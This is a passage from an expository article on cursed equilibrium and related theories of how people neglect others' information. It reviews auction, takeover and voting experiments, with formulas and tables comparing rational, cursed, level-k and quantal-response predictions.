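where the sum covers all possible observations. Players' own actions affect what they observe, so the best-fitting model can depend on what they do.

Suppose the buyer in the original car game considers only models in which an owner's answer is unrelated to the car's condition. If the buyer eventually learns the condition of every car, then in the best of these models half of all cars are peaches and half of all owners sell. A buyer who believes this model is fully cursed, because it gives a probability of 1/4 to each combination of answer and condition, although owners never offer a peach or keep a lemon.

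If the buyer learns only the condition of purchased cars, the belief that best fits this evidence is that every car is a lemon. The buyer is then right not to buy, but for the wrong reason. Eyster and Rabin's buyer and Esponda's can therefore share a wrong model and differ only in what they have seen.

Esponda and Pouzo prove that if people with such models play repeatedly and their behavior settles down, it settles on a Berk–Nash equilibrium. This explains how people could observe a great deal and remain cursed, since they never consider the right explanation. It doesn't explain why cursedness fades with experience, which would require people to start considering new models.

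Ran Spiegler represents mistaken models as diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen (2026), in *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*, credit him with bringing these diagrams into economics in 2016. In the car game, the correct diagram has arrows from the car's condition to both the seller's answer and the buyer's payoff. A buyer with false beliefs about sellers leaves out the arrow to the seller's answer. Cohen and Li think cursed players instead overlook the link between other players' information and their own payoff. Ambuehl and colleagues note that most economic applications of mistaken causal models remain theoretical, because economists have only begun to collect evidence on them.

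### Random mistakes

In *quantal response equilibrium*, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, players make random mistakes but make costly ones less often. They also correctly anticipate how often others make mistakes. In the usual version, a person who has to choose between buying and refusing, and who would lose L on average by buying, buys with probability

1/(1 + e^(λL)),

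where λ measures how sensitive the person is to payoffs.

Suppose a computer plays the seller in the car game and sells only lemons, so buying loses $500 on average. With λ at 0.002, a person buys 27 percent of the time. If all the amounts were ten times larger, the same person would buy less than 0.01 percent of the time. A fully cursed buyer would always buy, whatever the stakes.

Human sellers complicate the comparison because they make mistakes too. If peach owners accept more than half as often as lemon owners do, agreeing to buy is profitable. Random mistakes alone could therefore explain some trade. But however large the mistakes, they should never lead people to choose the worse of two options more than half the time.

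Random mistakes alone can't explain the behaviour in Magnani and Oprea's swapping experiment. Given how often subjects agreed to swap, someone whose clue favored the other object would lose roughly 40 cents to a dollar on the average completed swap. Refusing was the better choice, yet about two-thirds agreed.

Random mistakes can explain some behavior that cursedness can't, such as errors in private-value auctions. Eyster and Rabin see the two theories as complements and suggest combining them.

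### Too much trust in one's own information

Overconfident people overrate their own information, but the car buyer has none to overrate, so overconfidence can't explain the buyer's mistake. Overconfidence and cursedness also predict different behaviour when values are private.

Suppose you are bidding in a second-price auction for a painting you have seen only in a photograph. Similar paintings are worth $100 to you on average, but the photograph suggests this one is worth $140. If the errors in such impressions vary as much as the paintings' true values to you, you should expect it to be worth $120. Other bidders' impressions contain no information about your taste, so a cursed bidder correctly bids $120. An overconfident bidder who treats the photograph as perfectly accurate bids $140.

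Olivier Compte proposed in 2004 that winners tend to overbid, even when values are private, because the highest bidder is often someone whose error made them too optimistic. Crawford and Iriberri consider this less plausible for the experiments they study, because the subjects received exact signals with a clear meaning. Eyster and Rabin similarly doubt that people who draw a ball from an urn think their own draw is more informative than anyone else's.

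Cursedness can't explain every error about information. Crawford and Iriberri point out that in Samuelson and Bazerman's takeover experiments, both the informed and the uninformed side tended to act as if their partner had the same information they did. Cursed equilibrium predicts similar behaviour for uninformed buyers but not for informed sellers.

### Reasoning only a step or two ahead

*Level-k* theory drops the assumption that players predict each other correctly. It starts from an imagined level-0 player, who doesn't think strategically. A level-1 player responds as well as possible to level 0, a level-2 player responds to level 1, and so on. Crawford and Iriberri say that most people in earlier experiments behaved like level-1 or level-2 players, so level 0 exists mainly in other players' minds.

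The theory's predictions depend on what level-0 players do. Crawford and Iriberri consider two versions. A *random* level-0 bidder picks any bid in the possible range with equal probability, while a *truthful* one bids what the object seems to be worth based on their own signal.

A level-1 bidder expects others to bid at random, and so infers nothing about the item's value from winning. In second-price auctions, this bidder therefore bids exactly as a fully cursed bidder does. In first-price auctions, the two may bid differently because they have different beliefs about how likely a given bid is to win.

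In Avery and Kagel's auction of an object worth the sum of two signals, a level-1 bidder who has signal x and expects random bids will bid x + 2.5. A level-2 bidder with signal x expects a rival with signal y to bid y + 2.5, so winning seems to bring a profit of

x + y − (y + 2.5) = x − 2.5,

whatever the rival's signal. This bidder wants to win every time with a signal above $2.50 and never with a signal below it.

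| Signal | Rational bid | Level-1 bid | Level-2 bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | $3.00 | $4.00 | $3.50 or less |
| $2.00 | $4.00 | $4.50 | $3.50 or less |
| $3.00 | $6.00 | $5.50 | $6.50 or more |
| $3.50 | $7.00 | $6.00 | $6.50 or more |

An extra step of reasoning changes the bids drastically but doesn't necessarily improve them. It can be hard to tell from someone's bids how many steps they have taken. A truthful level-0 bidder also bids x + 2.5, so a level-1 player who expects truthful bids behaves exactly like the level-2 player in the last column of the table.

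Level-k theory can also explain overbidding with private values. In one example, two bidders in a first-price auction each know exactly what the object is worth to them. Each value lies between 0 and 1 and is below v with probability √v, so low values are common. In equilibrium, a bidder with value v bids v/3, and so does a cursed bidder. A level-1 bidder who expects every bid between 0 and 1 to be equally likely bids v/2. If high values were common instead, level-1 bidders could bid too little.

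Crawford and Iriberri compared the theories using the bids of inexperienced subjects in three common-value designs and one private-value design. Their level-k model allows for a mixture of bidder types, including some who follow the equilibrium. It fitted the common-value data better than Bayesian Nash or cursed equilibrium, and the private-value data better than Bayesian Nash or quantal response equilibrium. The most common type was level-1 bidders who expect others to bid randomly.

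This is good evidence that a single theory can cover both kinds of auction. It is weaker evidence against cursedness, since the most common kind of bidder ignores what winning reveals, just as a fully cursed bidder does. Crawford and Iriberri also mention an experiment in which Tibor Neugebauer and Reinhard Selten had people bid against computers that really did bid at random. At first, subjects bid too little more often than too much, so people seem to learn some of their overbidding.

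In a related theory that Eyster and Rabin proposed in their 2007 notes, each player believes that everyone else is fully cursed. In Avery and Kagel's auction, such a player would bid like the level-2 bidder in the table.

The theory's most striking predictions concern people who act in turn. Suppose ten people each have private evidence for A or B, and each person's action shows everyone how strongly they now favor one over the other. The second person's action reflects two pieces of evidence, but the third person thinks it reflects only one, so they count the first person's evidence twice. The fourth person counts it four times, and the tenth counts it 256 times. If the first person's evidence favors B and the other nine have equally strong evidence for A, the tenth person ends up undecided. Fully cursed people would ignore their predecessors and follow their own evidence.

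### Cursed players without equilibrium

Cohen and Li's *cursed rationalizability* still assumes that players neglect others' information, but not that they know how often others take each action. It allows any action that a cursed player could justify with some belief about the others, if the others are also cursed and everyone knows it.

The procedure for finding these actions starts with every action available to each type of each player. It deletes any action that is not the best cursed response to some belief about how the other players' types behave. It then repeats this step, allowing only beliefs in which others take actions that remain, until no more can be deleted. Players can be wrong about what others will do, but not about the probabilities of the other players' types.

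Cohen and Li prove that each round deletes the same actions as the standard procedure for rational players would in the χ-virtual game. The result therefore doesn't depend on the order of deletion, and a computer can find it efficiently. In the entry game, the procedure leaves the fully cursed café owner only the action of opening, which cursed equilibrium also predicts.

In other games, it allows more than cursed equilibrium does. In one of Cohen and Li's examples, Row sees whether a coin lands heads or tails, but Column does not. Each can call heads, call tails or take a safe payoff of 1. Row never wants to call falsely. With a true call, Row gets 4 if Column makes the same call, −4 if Column makes the opposite call and 0 if Column plays safe.

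Column's call makes no difference to Column's payoff unless Row calls falsely, rather than calling truthfully or playing safe. If Row calls falsely, making the opposite call to Row's pays Column 8 and making the same call pays −8. A fully cursed Column averages over the two sides of the coin, and so values the opposite call at 4 and the same call at −4.

Suppose Column expects Row to call tails when the coin lands tails and to play safe when it lands heads. Calling heads then seems to be worth ½ × 4 = 2, more than the safe payoff, but is actually worth nothing. Row might play this way if Row expects Column to call tails. Column would call tails if Column expected Row to call only heads, and Row would call only heads if Row expected Column to call heads.

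Each of these beliefs is defensible, but they can't all be true, so in cursed equilibrium everyone plays safe at every χ. Cursed rationalizability allows calls once χ reaches 1/2.

The two theories give the same limits when actions are *strategic complements*, which means that players want to do more of something when others do more of it. Suppose two partners each choose an effort from 0 to 10. A partner who puts in effort e while the other puts in x earns

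e(1 + θx) − e²/2,

where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 0.8 and only one partner knows which. The informed partner works harder when θ is 0.8, which is also when the other partner's effort is most productive. A cursed partner misses this connection.

Each pass in the following table first deletes efforts for the informed partner and then for the uninformed one.

| Passes | Efforts left for a fully cursed partner | Efforts left for a rational partner |
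|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 |
| 1 | 1.40 to 3.00 | 1.40 to 4.60 |
| 2 | 1.62 to 1.88 | 1.85 to 2.87 |
| 3 | 1.66 to 1.70 | 1.99 to 2.32 |
| No limit | 1.67 | 2.06 |

The final efforts are the equilibrium ones, so the partners can reach equilibrium without any experience of what the other does. Cohen and Li prove that in finite games with strategic complements, the highest actions left for each type form a cursed equilibrium, and so do the lowest. If the game has only one cursed equilibrium, the procedure finds it.

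### What separates cursed players from level-k players?

Cohen and Li also compare their procedure with level-k reasoning. In two-player games, the actions that survive the first round for fully cursed players are exactly those a level-1 player could choose if level-0 players can behave in any way, provided they behave the same whatever their type. Level-k theory can therefore explain any action that survives the whole procedure, but only if the modeller has enough freedom to choose how level-0 players behave. In the entry game, a level-1 café owner opens only if level-0 stores open at least two-thirds of the time. If those stores choose at random, they open half the time and the café owner stays out.

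Level-k thinking and cursed equilibrium make different predictions when players reason through more steps. Level-k players start with a false belief about how others behave but make correct inferences at each step. A level-2 café owner sees that the store will open only in a good district and stays out, whatever level-0 players do. A fully cursed café owner opens after any number of steps, because at each one she ignores what the store owner's choice reveals about the district. An experiment could separate the theories by finding people who clearly predict the store owner's choice and seeing whether they still open the café.

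### Which experiments need the equilibrium assumption?

The procedure deletes too little when one player can prevent any deal. If a buyer expects the seller to refuse every offer, all offers are equally good, so none can be deleted. Cohen and Li therefore add a *cautious refinement*, which requires each player in the first round to assign at least a small probability to everything the others could do. Later rounds don't require this, because repeating it could make the result depend on the order of deletion.

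(Eyster, Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin have their own definition of cursed rationalizability for trade between two people. It allows a trade whenever both sides would want it on their own information alone. Cohen and Li show that, leaving aside cases of exact indifference, the cautious refinement allows the same trades.)

The table shows what the cautious procedure allows for rational players and for fully cursed players, alongside what people did. The auction bids come from Eyster and Rabin's fitted line for inexperienced bidders.

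| Experiment | Rational players | Fully cursed players | Average observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover, values $1.50 to $6.00 | $2.76 to $3.23 | $3.42 to $3.70 | $3.78 |
| Takeover, values $0.50 to $1.00 | $0.86 to $1.00 | $0.76 to $0.86 | $0.74 |
| Avery and Kagel's auction, signal $1 | $2.00 to $5.00 | $3.50 | $3.95 |
| Avery and Kagel's auction, signal $4 | $5.00 to $8.00 | $6.50 | $6.95 |

The takeover offers are strong evidence that the buyers were not rational, because no cautious belief about the seller could justify them. This conclusion does not require assuming that the buyers were in equilibrium.

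The auction evidence is less clear. Fully cursed bidders should bid x + 2.5 whatever they expect from their rival, so this prediction doesn't depend on equilibrium. But rational bidders could justify any bid from x + 1 to x + 4, and the average bids fall well within that range. The data reject the Bayesian Nash bid of 2x but don't rule out rational bidding with mistaken expectations.

When one bidder got an extra dollar from winning, that bidder won 62 to 71 percent of the auctions, closer to the 78 percent expected from fully cursed bidders than to the 100 percent expected in Bayesian Nash equilibrium.

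In Søvik's betting game, even more behaviour is consistent with rational play. When a refused bet costs nothing, the cautious procedure allows both rational players and cursed players with χ below 7/8 to bet or refuse in each of the three situations where the chain of reasoning implies refusal. Fully cursed players must bet in all three. The bets people made are therefore consistent with full cursedness, but they could also come from rational players who misjudged their opponents.

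Other estimates of χ depend more heavily on the assumption that players are in equilibrium. In a first-price auction, even a fully cursed bidder has to predict rivals' bids to decide how far below their own estimate to bid. A partly cursed juror needs to know how the others vote to judge what being pivotal means. Unless researchers measure what players expect, they may mistake wrong predictions about others' actions for a failure to infer what others know.

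## Is the error about other people, or about thinking through contingencies?

Experimenters can control what players expect from an opponent by removing the opponent or replacing it with a computer whose rule the players know. If the cursed player's error comes from false beliefs about other people, it should then disappear. If it comes from failing to work out what an event such as winning would imply, it should remain.

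An experiment of this kind may show that players don't hold the false beliefs the theory assumes, yet not refute the theory's predictions, because the same formula also fits players who know what others do but fail to use that knowledge. To refute the predictions, an experimenter has to find behavior inconsistent with every χ between 0 and 1.

### The takeover game without a seller

Charness and Levin (2009), in *The Origin of the Winner's Curse*, turned the takeover game into a task for one person, with instructions that never mentioned a seller. Each subject saw 100 cards on a screen, with values from 0 to 99. The computer shuffled the cards and turned them face down, and the subject entered a bid and picked a card. If the bid was at least as high as the card's value, the subject paid the bid and received one and a half times the value. Otherwise the subject neither paid nor received anything.

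The best bid is 0, as in the original game. Strictly, cursed equilibrium predicts nothing here, since there is no other player. Charness and Levin worked out what it would predict if the card counted as a seller, and also ran versions with other values:

| Values of the cards | Rational bid | Fully cursed bid | What subjects bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 99 | 0 | About 37.5 | 29 to 39 on average |
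| 20 to 119 | 40 | About 62.5 | 63 to 68 on average |
| Half 0, half 99 | 0 | 0 | 0 in 30 to 59 percent of bids |
| Half 20, half 119 | 20 | 20 | 20 in 49 to 58 percent of bids |

(The ranges cover sessions with different instructions or a different order of tasks, and the averages leave out a few bids above the highest card.)

In the first two versions, subjects had no seller to misjudge but still bid roughly what a fully cursed buyer would, so false beliefs about other people can't be the reason. Such beliefs may still make the error worse when there is a seller, since most offers in earlier takeover experiments were between 50 and 75 on this scale. But those experiments had different subjects and instructions, so the comparison is loose.

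The versions with only two values are a problem for the theory's predictions. When half the cards are worth 0 and half 99, any bid below 99 buys only the worthless cards. A fully cursed bidder knows that such a bid succeeds half the time but expects to get an average card, worth 74.25 to the bidder. The lowest bid therefore looks best. A bid of 99 buys every card, so there is no selection to neglect, and a bidder with any χ can see that this bid loses 99 − 74.25 = 24.75 on average. Yet most nonzero bids were 99 or 100.

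These subjects understood part of the problem, because they avoided the pointless bids in between. They may have worked out what bid would get a good card and forgotten that the same bid would also buy the bad ones. But bidding 99 here loses twice as much on average as bidding 68 in the version with 100 values, which loses about 12.

A taste for gambling is not a good explanation for the subjects' bids. Charness and Levin gave 86 other people a choice between four lotteries with the same possible gains and losses as four of the bids, and about 80 percent chose the equivalent of the best bid. The lotteries spelled out the outcomes, so people no longer had to imagine them. Boredom with bidding 0 and never buying anything of value is not a good explanation either. When the cards were worth 20 or 119, a bid of 20 made a profit half the time, but almost half of the subjects' bids were still for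 other amounts.

Longer instructions with more examples reduced the error, but 30 rounds of experience did little to reduce it. Subjects tended to raise their bids after a round in which they bought nothing and to lower them after a purchase, even a profitable one.

Charness and Levin conclude that the winner's curse comes from difficulty reasoning about future events, made worse by difficulty with probabilities. They acknowledge that Eyster and Rabin had offered a less literal account, in which players understand that higher offers succeed more often but don't think through why. Charness and Levin's results with 100 values fit that account well, but their results with two values fit it only if the formula is changed.

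### Bidding against yourself

Ivanov, Levin and Niederle (2010), in *Can Relaxation of Beliefs Rationalize the Winner's Curse?*, point out that Charness and Levin had no treatment with a human seller, so they couldn't measure how much difference one makes. People may also reason differently when they face another person. Ivanov and colleagues therefore had subjects bid against other people first and then against a computer that copied their own bids.

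They used a second-price auction with two bidders in which the object is worth the *higher* of the two signals. If your signal is x, the object is worth at least x, so bidding below x can only make you miss a chance to buy it for less than it is worth. Neither bidder should therefore bid below their signal. If you bid more than x and win at a price above x, that price is your rival's bid, which is at least as high as their own signal. The price is then at least as high as both signals, so you gain nothing and may lose money. A rational bidder therefore bids exactly x.

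This argument assumes only that the rival won't bid less than the object is certain to be worth, so you don't need to predict their bids.

A fully cursed bidder bids what the object is worth on average given their own signal. Suppose that both signals are equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. With probability x, the rival's signal is lower and the object is worth x. With probability 1 − x, the rival's signal is higher, and it is then (1 + x)/2 on average. The fully cursed bid is therefore

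r(x) = x · x + (1 − x) · (1 + x)/2 = (1 + x²)/2.

For other values of χ, the bid is a weighted average of this amount and x:

b(x) = (1 − χ)x + χ(1 + x²)/2 = x + χ(1 − x)²/2.

Cursed bidders overbid at every signal below 1, and they overbid most when their signals are lowest. With a signal of 0, a fully cursed bidder bids 1/2. The bidder hopes that the rival has a high signal but doesn't see that a rival with a high signal would usually win. The average price is 7/12 when both bidders are fully cursed, compared with 1/3 when both are rational. The object is worth 2/3 on average, so fully cursed winners still make a small profit and don't suffer a winner's curse in the strict sense.

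In the experiment, signals were whole numbers from 0 to 10, which changes the fully cursed bid to (x² + x + 110)/22:

| Signal | Rational bid | Bid at χ = 0.5 | Fully cursed bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.50 | 5.00 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 4.27 | 5.55 |
| 5 | 5.00 | 5.68 | 6.36 |
| 8 | 8.00 | 8.14 | 8.27 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |

(Ivanov and colleagues derived the cursed bids for continuous signals and only suspected that they also hold for whole numbers. Costa-Gomes and Shimoji later confirmed this for fully cursed bidders who bid in whole cents. With a signal of 5, for example, such a bidder chooses at random between 6.36 and 6.37.)

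In the first part, each subject bid in 11 auctions against other students, receiving every signal once and getting no feedback. In the second part, they bid in 11 more auctions against a computer that copied their own earlier bids. If a subject had bid 7 with a signal of 4, the computer also bid 7 when its signal was 4. Subjects knew this, and in one version they could see their earlier bids. In another version, nobody could bid below their signal in either part.

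Someone who had always overbid now faced an opponent who always overbid, and could do no better than bid their signal. Ivanov and colleagues called a subject an overbidder if at least six of the 11 bids were clearly above the signal but no higher than 10:

| Version | Overbidders in the first part | Still overbidders in the second | Mostly bid their signal or less in the second |
|---|---|---|---|
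| Main | 25 of 62 | 14 | 6 |
| Subjects could see their earlier bids | 18 of 46 | 10 | 4 |
| No bids below the signal | 19 of 26 | 14 | 3 |

The persistent overbidders in the main version did not lower their median bids in the second part. Only 23 percent of their bids were best responses to their own earlier behaviour. The ban on low bids let subjects be certain that their rival would not underbid, yet the average overbid was almost the same size as without the ban.

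On the literal reading, a fully cursed bidder thinks that a rival with a signal of 10 might bid as little as 5. That is hard to believe of a rival who is copying your own bids, especially when those bids are on the screen. Ivanov and colleagues conclude that their results cast serious doubt on false beliefs as the cause of the winner's curse.

But the formula predicts this lack of change if bidders fail to connect winning with the rival's signal. A fully cursed bidder who values the object at r(x) should bid r(x) whether the rival is a stranger, a copy of themselves, or someone who can't underbid. Ivanov and colleagues recognize this possibility but find it theoretically awkward, because the formal definition has players update perfectly from false beliefs. They also doubt that it would work for people who update partly. The χ-virtual game largely removes this difficulty, since it gives the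 same bids under both readings at every χ.

Other bids in the experiment contradict the predictions of cursedness under either reading. In the main version, about 31 percent of subjects mostly bid either below their signal or above 10, the most the object could be worth.

### How much of the overbidding was a mistake?

Costa-Gomes and Shimoji (2015) reply in *A Comment on "Can Relaxation of Beliefs Rationalize the Winner's Curse?"* that Ivanov and colleagues misused theoretical arguments and that some of the data are compatible with belief-based theories. They object in part that bidding against a known program is a one-person decision, so arguments about how rational players respond to each other don't apply.

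Suppose that all your bids in the first part were 5 or more, and you now have a signal of 3. Every bid below 5 loses to the computer and earns nothing, so a bid of 4.50 looks like overbidding but earns the same as a bid of 3. When Costa-Gomes and Shimoji used a broader definition of overbidders, the subjects who met it clearly overbid in the second part at only four of the 11 signals. This weakens the evidence that overbidding persisted, but it doesn't explain why so few of the persistent overbidders' bids were best responses.

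Camerer, Nunnari and Palfrey (2016), in *Quantal response and nonequilibrium beliefs explain overbidding in maximum-value auctions*, defend theories of mistaken beliefs in another way, by adding random mistakes. Overbidding in this auction can cost the bidder very little. If your signal is 2 and your rival bids their signal of 7, a bid of 9 wins an object worth 7 for a price of 7. Overbidding never loses money against a rival who always bids their signal. People who often make mistakes that cost them little will therefore overbid often, which makes overbidding more expensive for others.

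Camerer and colleagues repeated the experiment with 46 students at Caltech, who could see their earlier bids in the second part. Median bids were between about 3 and 5 for signals below 5, and only slightly above the signal for higher ones. Bids changed little in the second part, as in Ivanov and colleagues' sessions at Ohio State University.

They then fitted several models to the first part of each experiment. In the measure of fit below, 0 means the model does no better than assuming random bids, and 1 means it matches the observed frequencies exactly. All three models let people differ in how prone they are to random mistakes.

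| Model | Fit at Caltech | Fit at Ohio State |
|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes only | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Random mistakes and cursedness | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Random mistakes and level-k thinking | 0.59 | 0.61 |

The estimate of χ was 0.2 at Caltech and 0.5 at Ohio State. Cursedness improved the fit significantly at Caltech, but random mistakes explained most of the bidding in both places. The Ohio State bids were much more erratic. More than a quarter of those subjects bid at least 100 at some point, and some bid the maximum of 1,000,000. If the model had assumed that everyone there was equally prone to mistakes, its best fit would have been completely random bidding.

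Camerer and colleagues also used each person's bids in the first part to predict their bids in the second. The models predict little change between the parts, because careless bidders remain careless and people who bid their signal in the first part now face an opponent against whom overbidding does not lower their payoff. For 36 of the 46 Caltech subjects, the model with only random mistakes predicted the second part far better than the assumption that they responded almost perfectly to their own earlier bids.

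This is a good defence of the models' predictions, but not of the claim that bidders hold false beliefs about their opponents. Camerer and colleagues apply cursed equilibrium to the second part by assuming that bidders know the computer's strategy and are still as cursed as before. They see no reason for a bidder to start accounting for the link between bids and signals. That is plausible, but a bidder who knows the strategy and neglects what it implies is not mistaken about the opponent.

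### Votes that people see and votes they imagine

If the difficulty is imagining an event, people should do better once the event has happened. Esponda and Vespa (2014) tested this in a voting experiment. A ball is either red or blue, and two computers cast votes that depend on its color. If it is red, both vote red. If it is blue, each votes blue with a known probability and red otherwise. The subject, who doesn't know the color, casts the third vote and earns money if the majority is right.

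The subject's vote matters only if the computers disagree, which can happen only when the ball is blue. The subject should therefore vote blue, however likely red is. Suppose the probability of red is 0.7. By Lemma 1, a cursed subject thinks that if their vote is pivotal, the ball is blue with probability 1 − 0.7χ, and so votes red if χ is above about 0.71.

Between 50 and 80 percent of subjects failed to vote optimally, depending on the feedback they received. Experience and hints did not solve the problem. But subjects had much less trouble when they saw the computers' votes before casting their own.

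Since subjects knew the computers' rule in both versions, false beliefs about opponents can't explain the errors or the difference between the versions. The difference contradicts Eyster and Rabin's original definition, under which a person with a given χ votes the same way in both. But it fits Cohen and Li's theory, in which players learn from observed events but not from hypothetical ones. Ngangoué and Weizsäcker found the same pattern among traders. Philippos Louis has also compared games with simultaneous and sequential moves to separate reasoning about other people from thinking through contingencies.

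Imagining an event may be difficult partly because it is uncertain. Alejandro Martínez-Marquina, Muriel Niederle and Emanuel Vespa examined this in a takeover experiment published in 2019. Suppose a firm is equally likely to be worth 20 or 120 to its owner, and is worth 50% more to the buyer. In the version without uncertainty, there are two firms, one of each value, and the buyer makes the same offer to both.

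| Offer | Profit from the cheap firm | Profit from the valuable firm | Total if both firms exist | Average if only one exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | No purchase | 10 | 5 |
| 120 | −90 | 60 | −30 | −15 |

In both versions, the buyer has to consider the same two cases and the same selection of firms, and the calculation differs only in that everything is divided by two in the uncertain version. Subjects nevertheless chose better when both firms existed for certain. Martínez-Marquina and colleagues conclude that uncertainty accounts for a substantial part of people's difficulty with hypothetical reasoning. Cursed equilibrium cannot capture this effect, because χ measures only how far a player neglects the link between actions and information.

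Esponda and Vespa (2024) later found a similar failure in problems that have nothing to do with other people's information. They compared standard versions of several problems with versions that directed subjects' attention to the cases in which their choice would matter. One was the Ellsberg paradox, in which people prefer bets with known odds in a way that no single set of probabilities can justify. Differences between subjects' choices in the two versions accounted for a large part of the anomalies. Cursedness could therefore be one consequence of a more general difficulty with thinking about cases that have not yet happened.

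People differ in how well they handle this difficulty. In the working-paper version of their study of Dutch auctions, Levin, Peck and Ivanov (2015) measured how well subjects revised probabilities and how well they reasoned about problems that didn't involve probabilities. Both skills helped subjects avoid the winner's curse.

### Predicting the rival and imagining a win

Subjects in experiments with computer opponents no longer have to predict what another person will do, but unless the experiment is designed carefully, they may also find it easier to work out what winning means. Koch and Penczynski (2018) measured the two difficulties separately in *The Winner's Curse: Conditional Reasoning and Belief Formation*.

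In their first-price auction, two bidders compete for an object of unknown value. One bidder's signal is 3 above the value and the other's is 3 below, but neither knows which they have. If your signal is 125, either the object is worth 122 and your rival's signal is 119, or it is worth 128 and your rival's signal is 131. Each bid must be within 8 of the bidder's signal.

If you and your rival both bid the same amount below your signals, you win only when your signal is higher. The object is then worth 122. In equilibrium, both bidders bid 8 below their signals, the lowest bid allowed.

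Koch and Penczynski then built a second game with the same best responses but no signals. Both players learn that the object is worth either 122 or 128, and the rules spell out what each outcome means:

- If you bid at least 6 more than your rival, you win, and the two values are equally likely.
- If you bid at least 6 less, you lose.
- If the bids are closer than that, each of you wins half the time, and the object is worth 122.

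Players of this game don't have to work out what winning implies, because the rules tell them. In both games, some subjects played against a computer that followed a simple, known rule, which also removed the need to predict the opponent. The results below use a scale on which 0 is equilibrium play and 1 is random play:

| | Known computer rule | Human opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Rules say what winning implies | 0.29 | 0.49 |
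| Bidder has to work it out | 0.47 | 0.81 |

The difficulty of working out what winning implies moved bids 0.18 away from equilibrium on its own, and the difficulty of predicting the opponent moved them 0.20. Together they moved bids by 0.52, more than the sum of the two, which may explain why helping subjects with only one leaves so much error. Charness and Levin's cards and Ivanov and colleagues' copied bids still left subjects to work out what a successful bid implied, so the errors that remained don't show that predicting opponents is easy in an ordinary auction.

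Cursed equilibrium assumes that players know how often others make each bid, even if they misunderstand how those bids depend on private information. The effect of predicting the opponent casts doubt on this assumption. If people bid better after someone tells them the opponent's rule, they probably didn't know how often the opponent would make each bid.

The other effect does not fit the formal theory well either. Suppose you have a signal of 125 and know that your rival will bid their own signal, either 119 or 131. A bid just above 119 wins half the time and earns about 3 when it wins, because the object is then worth 122. A fully cursed bidder expects the object to be worth 125, and so expects a profit of about 6, but chooses the same bid. Winning against both signals would take a bid of 131, which would look unprofitable to a bidder whether or not they were cursed.

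Against a rival with a known bidding rule, rational and fully cursed bidders choose differently only if the rival bids more than 3 above their own signal. In equilibrium, bidders bid 8 below their signals whatever the value of χ. If subjects still overbid against a predictable and moderate rival, they are making an error other than the one χ measures. They may have trouble working out when they will win. Cursedness can still raise bids against human rivals, whose bids are uncertain.

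Bidders may also make mistakes before they consider their rivals. In *The Common Probability Auction Puzzle*, subjects bid differently when the uncertainty was about probabilities instead of values, mainly because they estimated the object's worth differently, not because they bid differently for a given estimate.

### Do people overbid to beat other people?

Some comparisons between computer and human opponents point to motives rather than reasoning. In an experiment published in 2008, van den Bos and colleagues found that people bid almost rationally in common-value auctions against computers but suffered the winner's curse against other people, even when the researchers removed the need to work out the correct strategy. They concluded that people value beating a human rival and will lose money to do so.

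A desire to win, which neither reading of cursed equilibrium allows for, could make people overbid even if they misunderstand nothing, but it can't be the whole explanation. Charness and Levin's subjects overbid with nobody to beat, and the persistent overbidders in Ivanov and colleagues' experiment bid as much against the computer as they had against people.

Koch and Penczynski's results allow a more direct check, because some of their subjects played against people only after playing against the computer. These subjects bid closer to equilibrium than those who faced people from the start, by 0.15 on the same scale. Both groups had human rivals to beat, so rivalry alone doesn't explain the difference. Practice against the computer may have given the first group an initial idea of how an opponent might bid, which is what Koch and Penczynski intended it to do.
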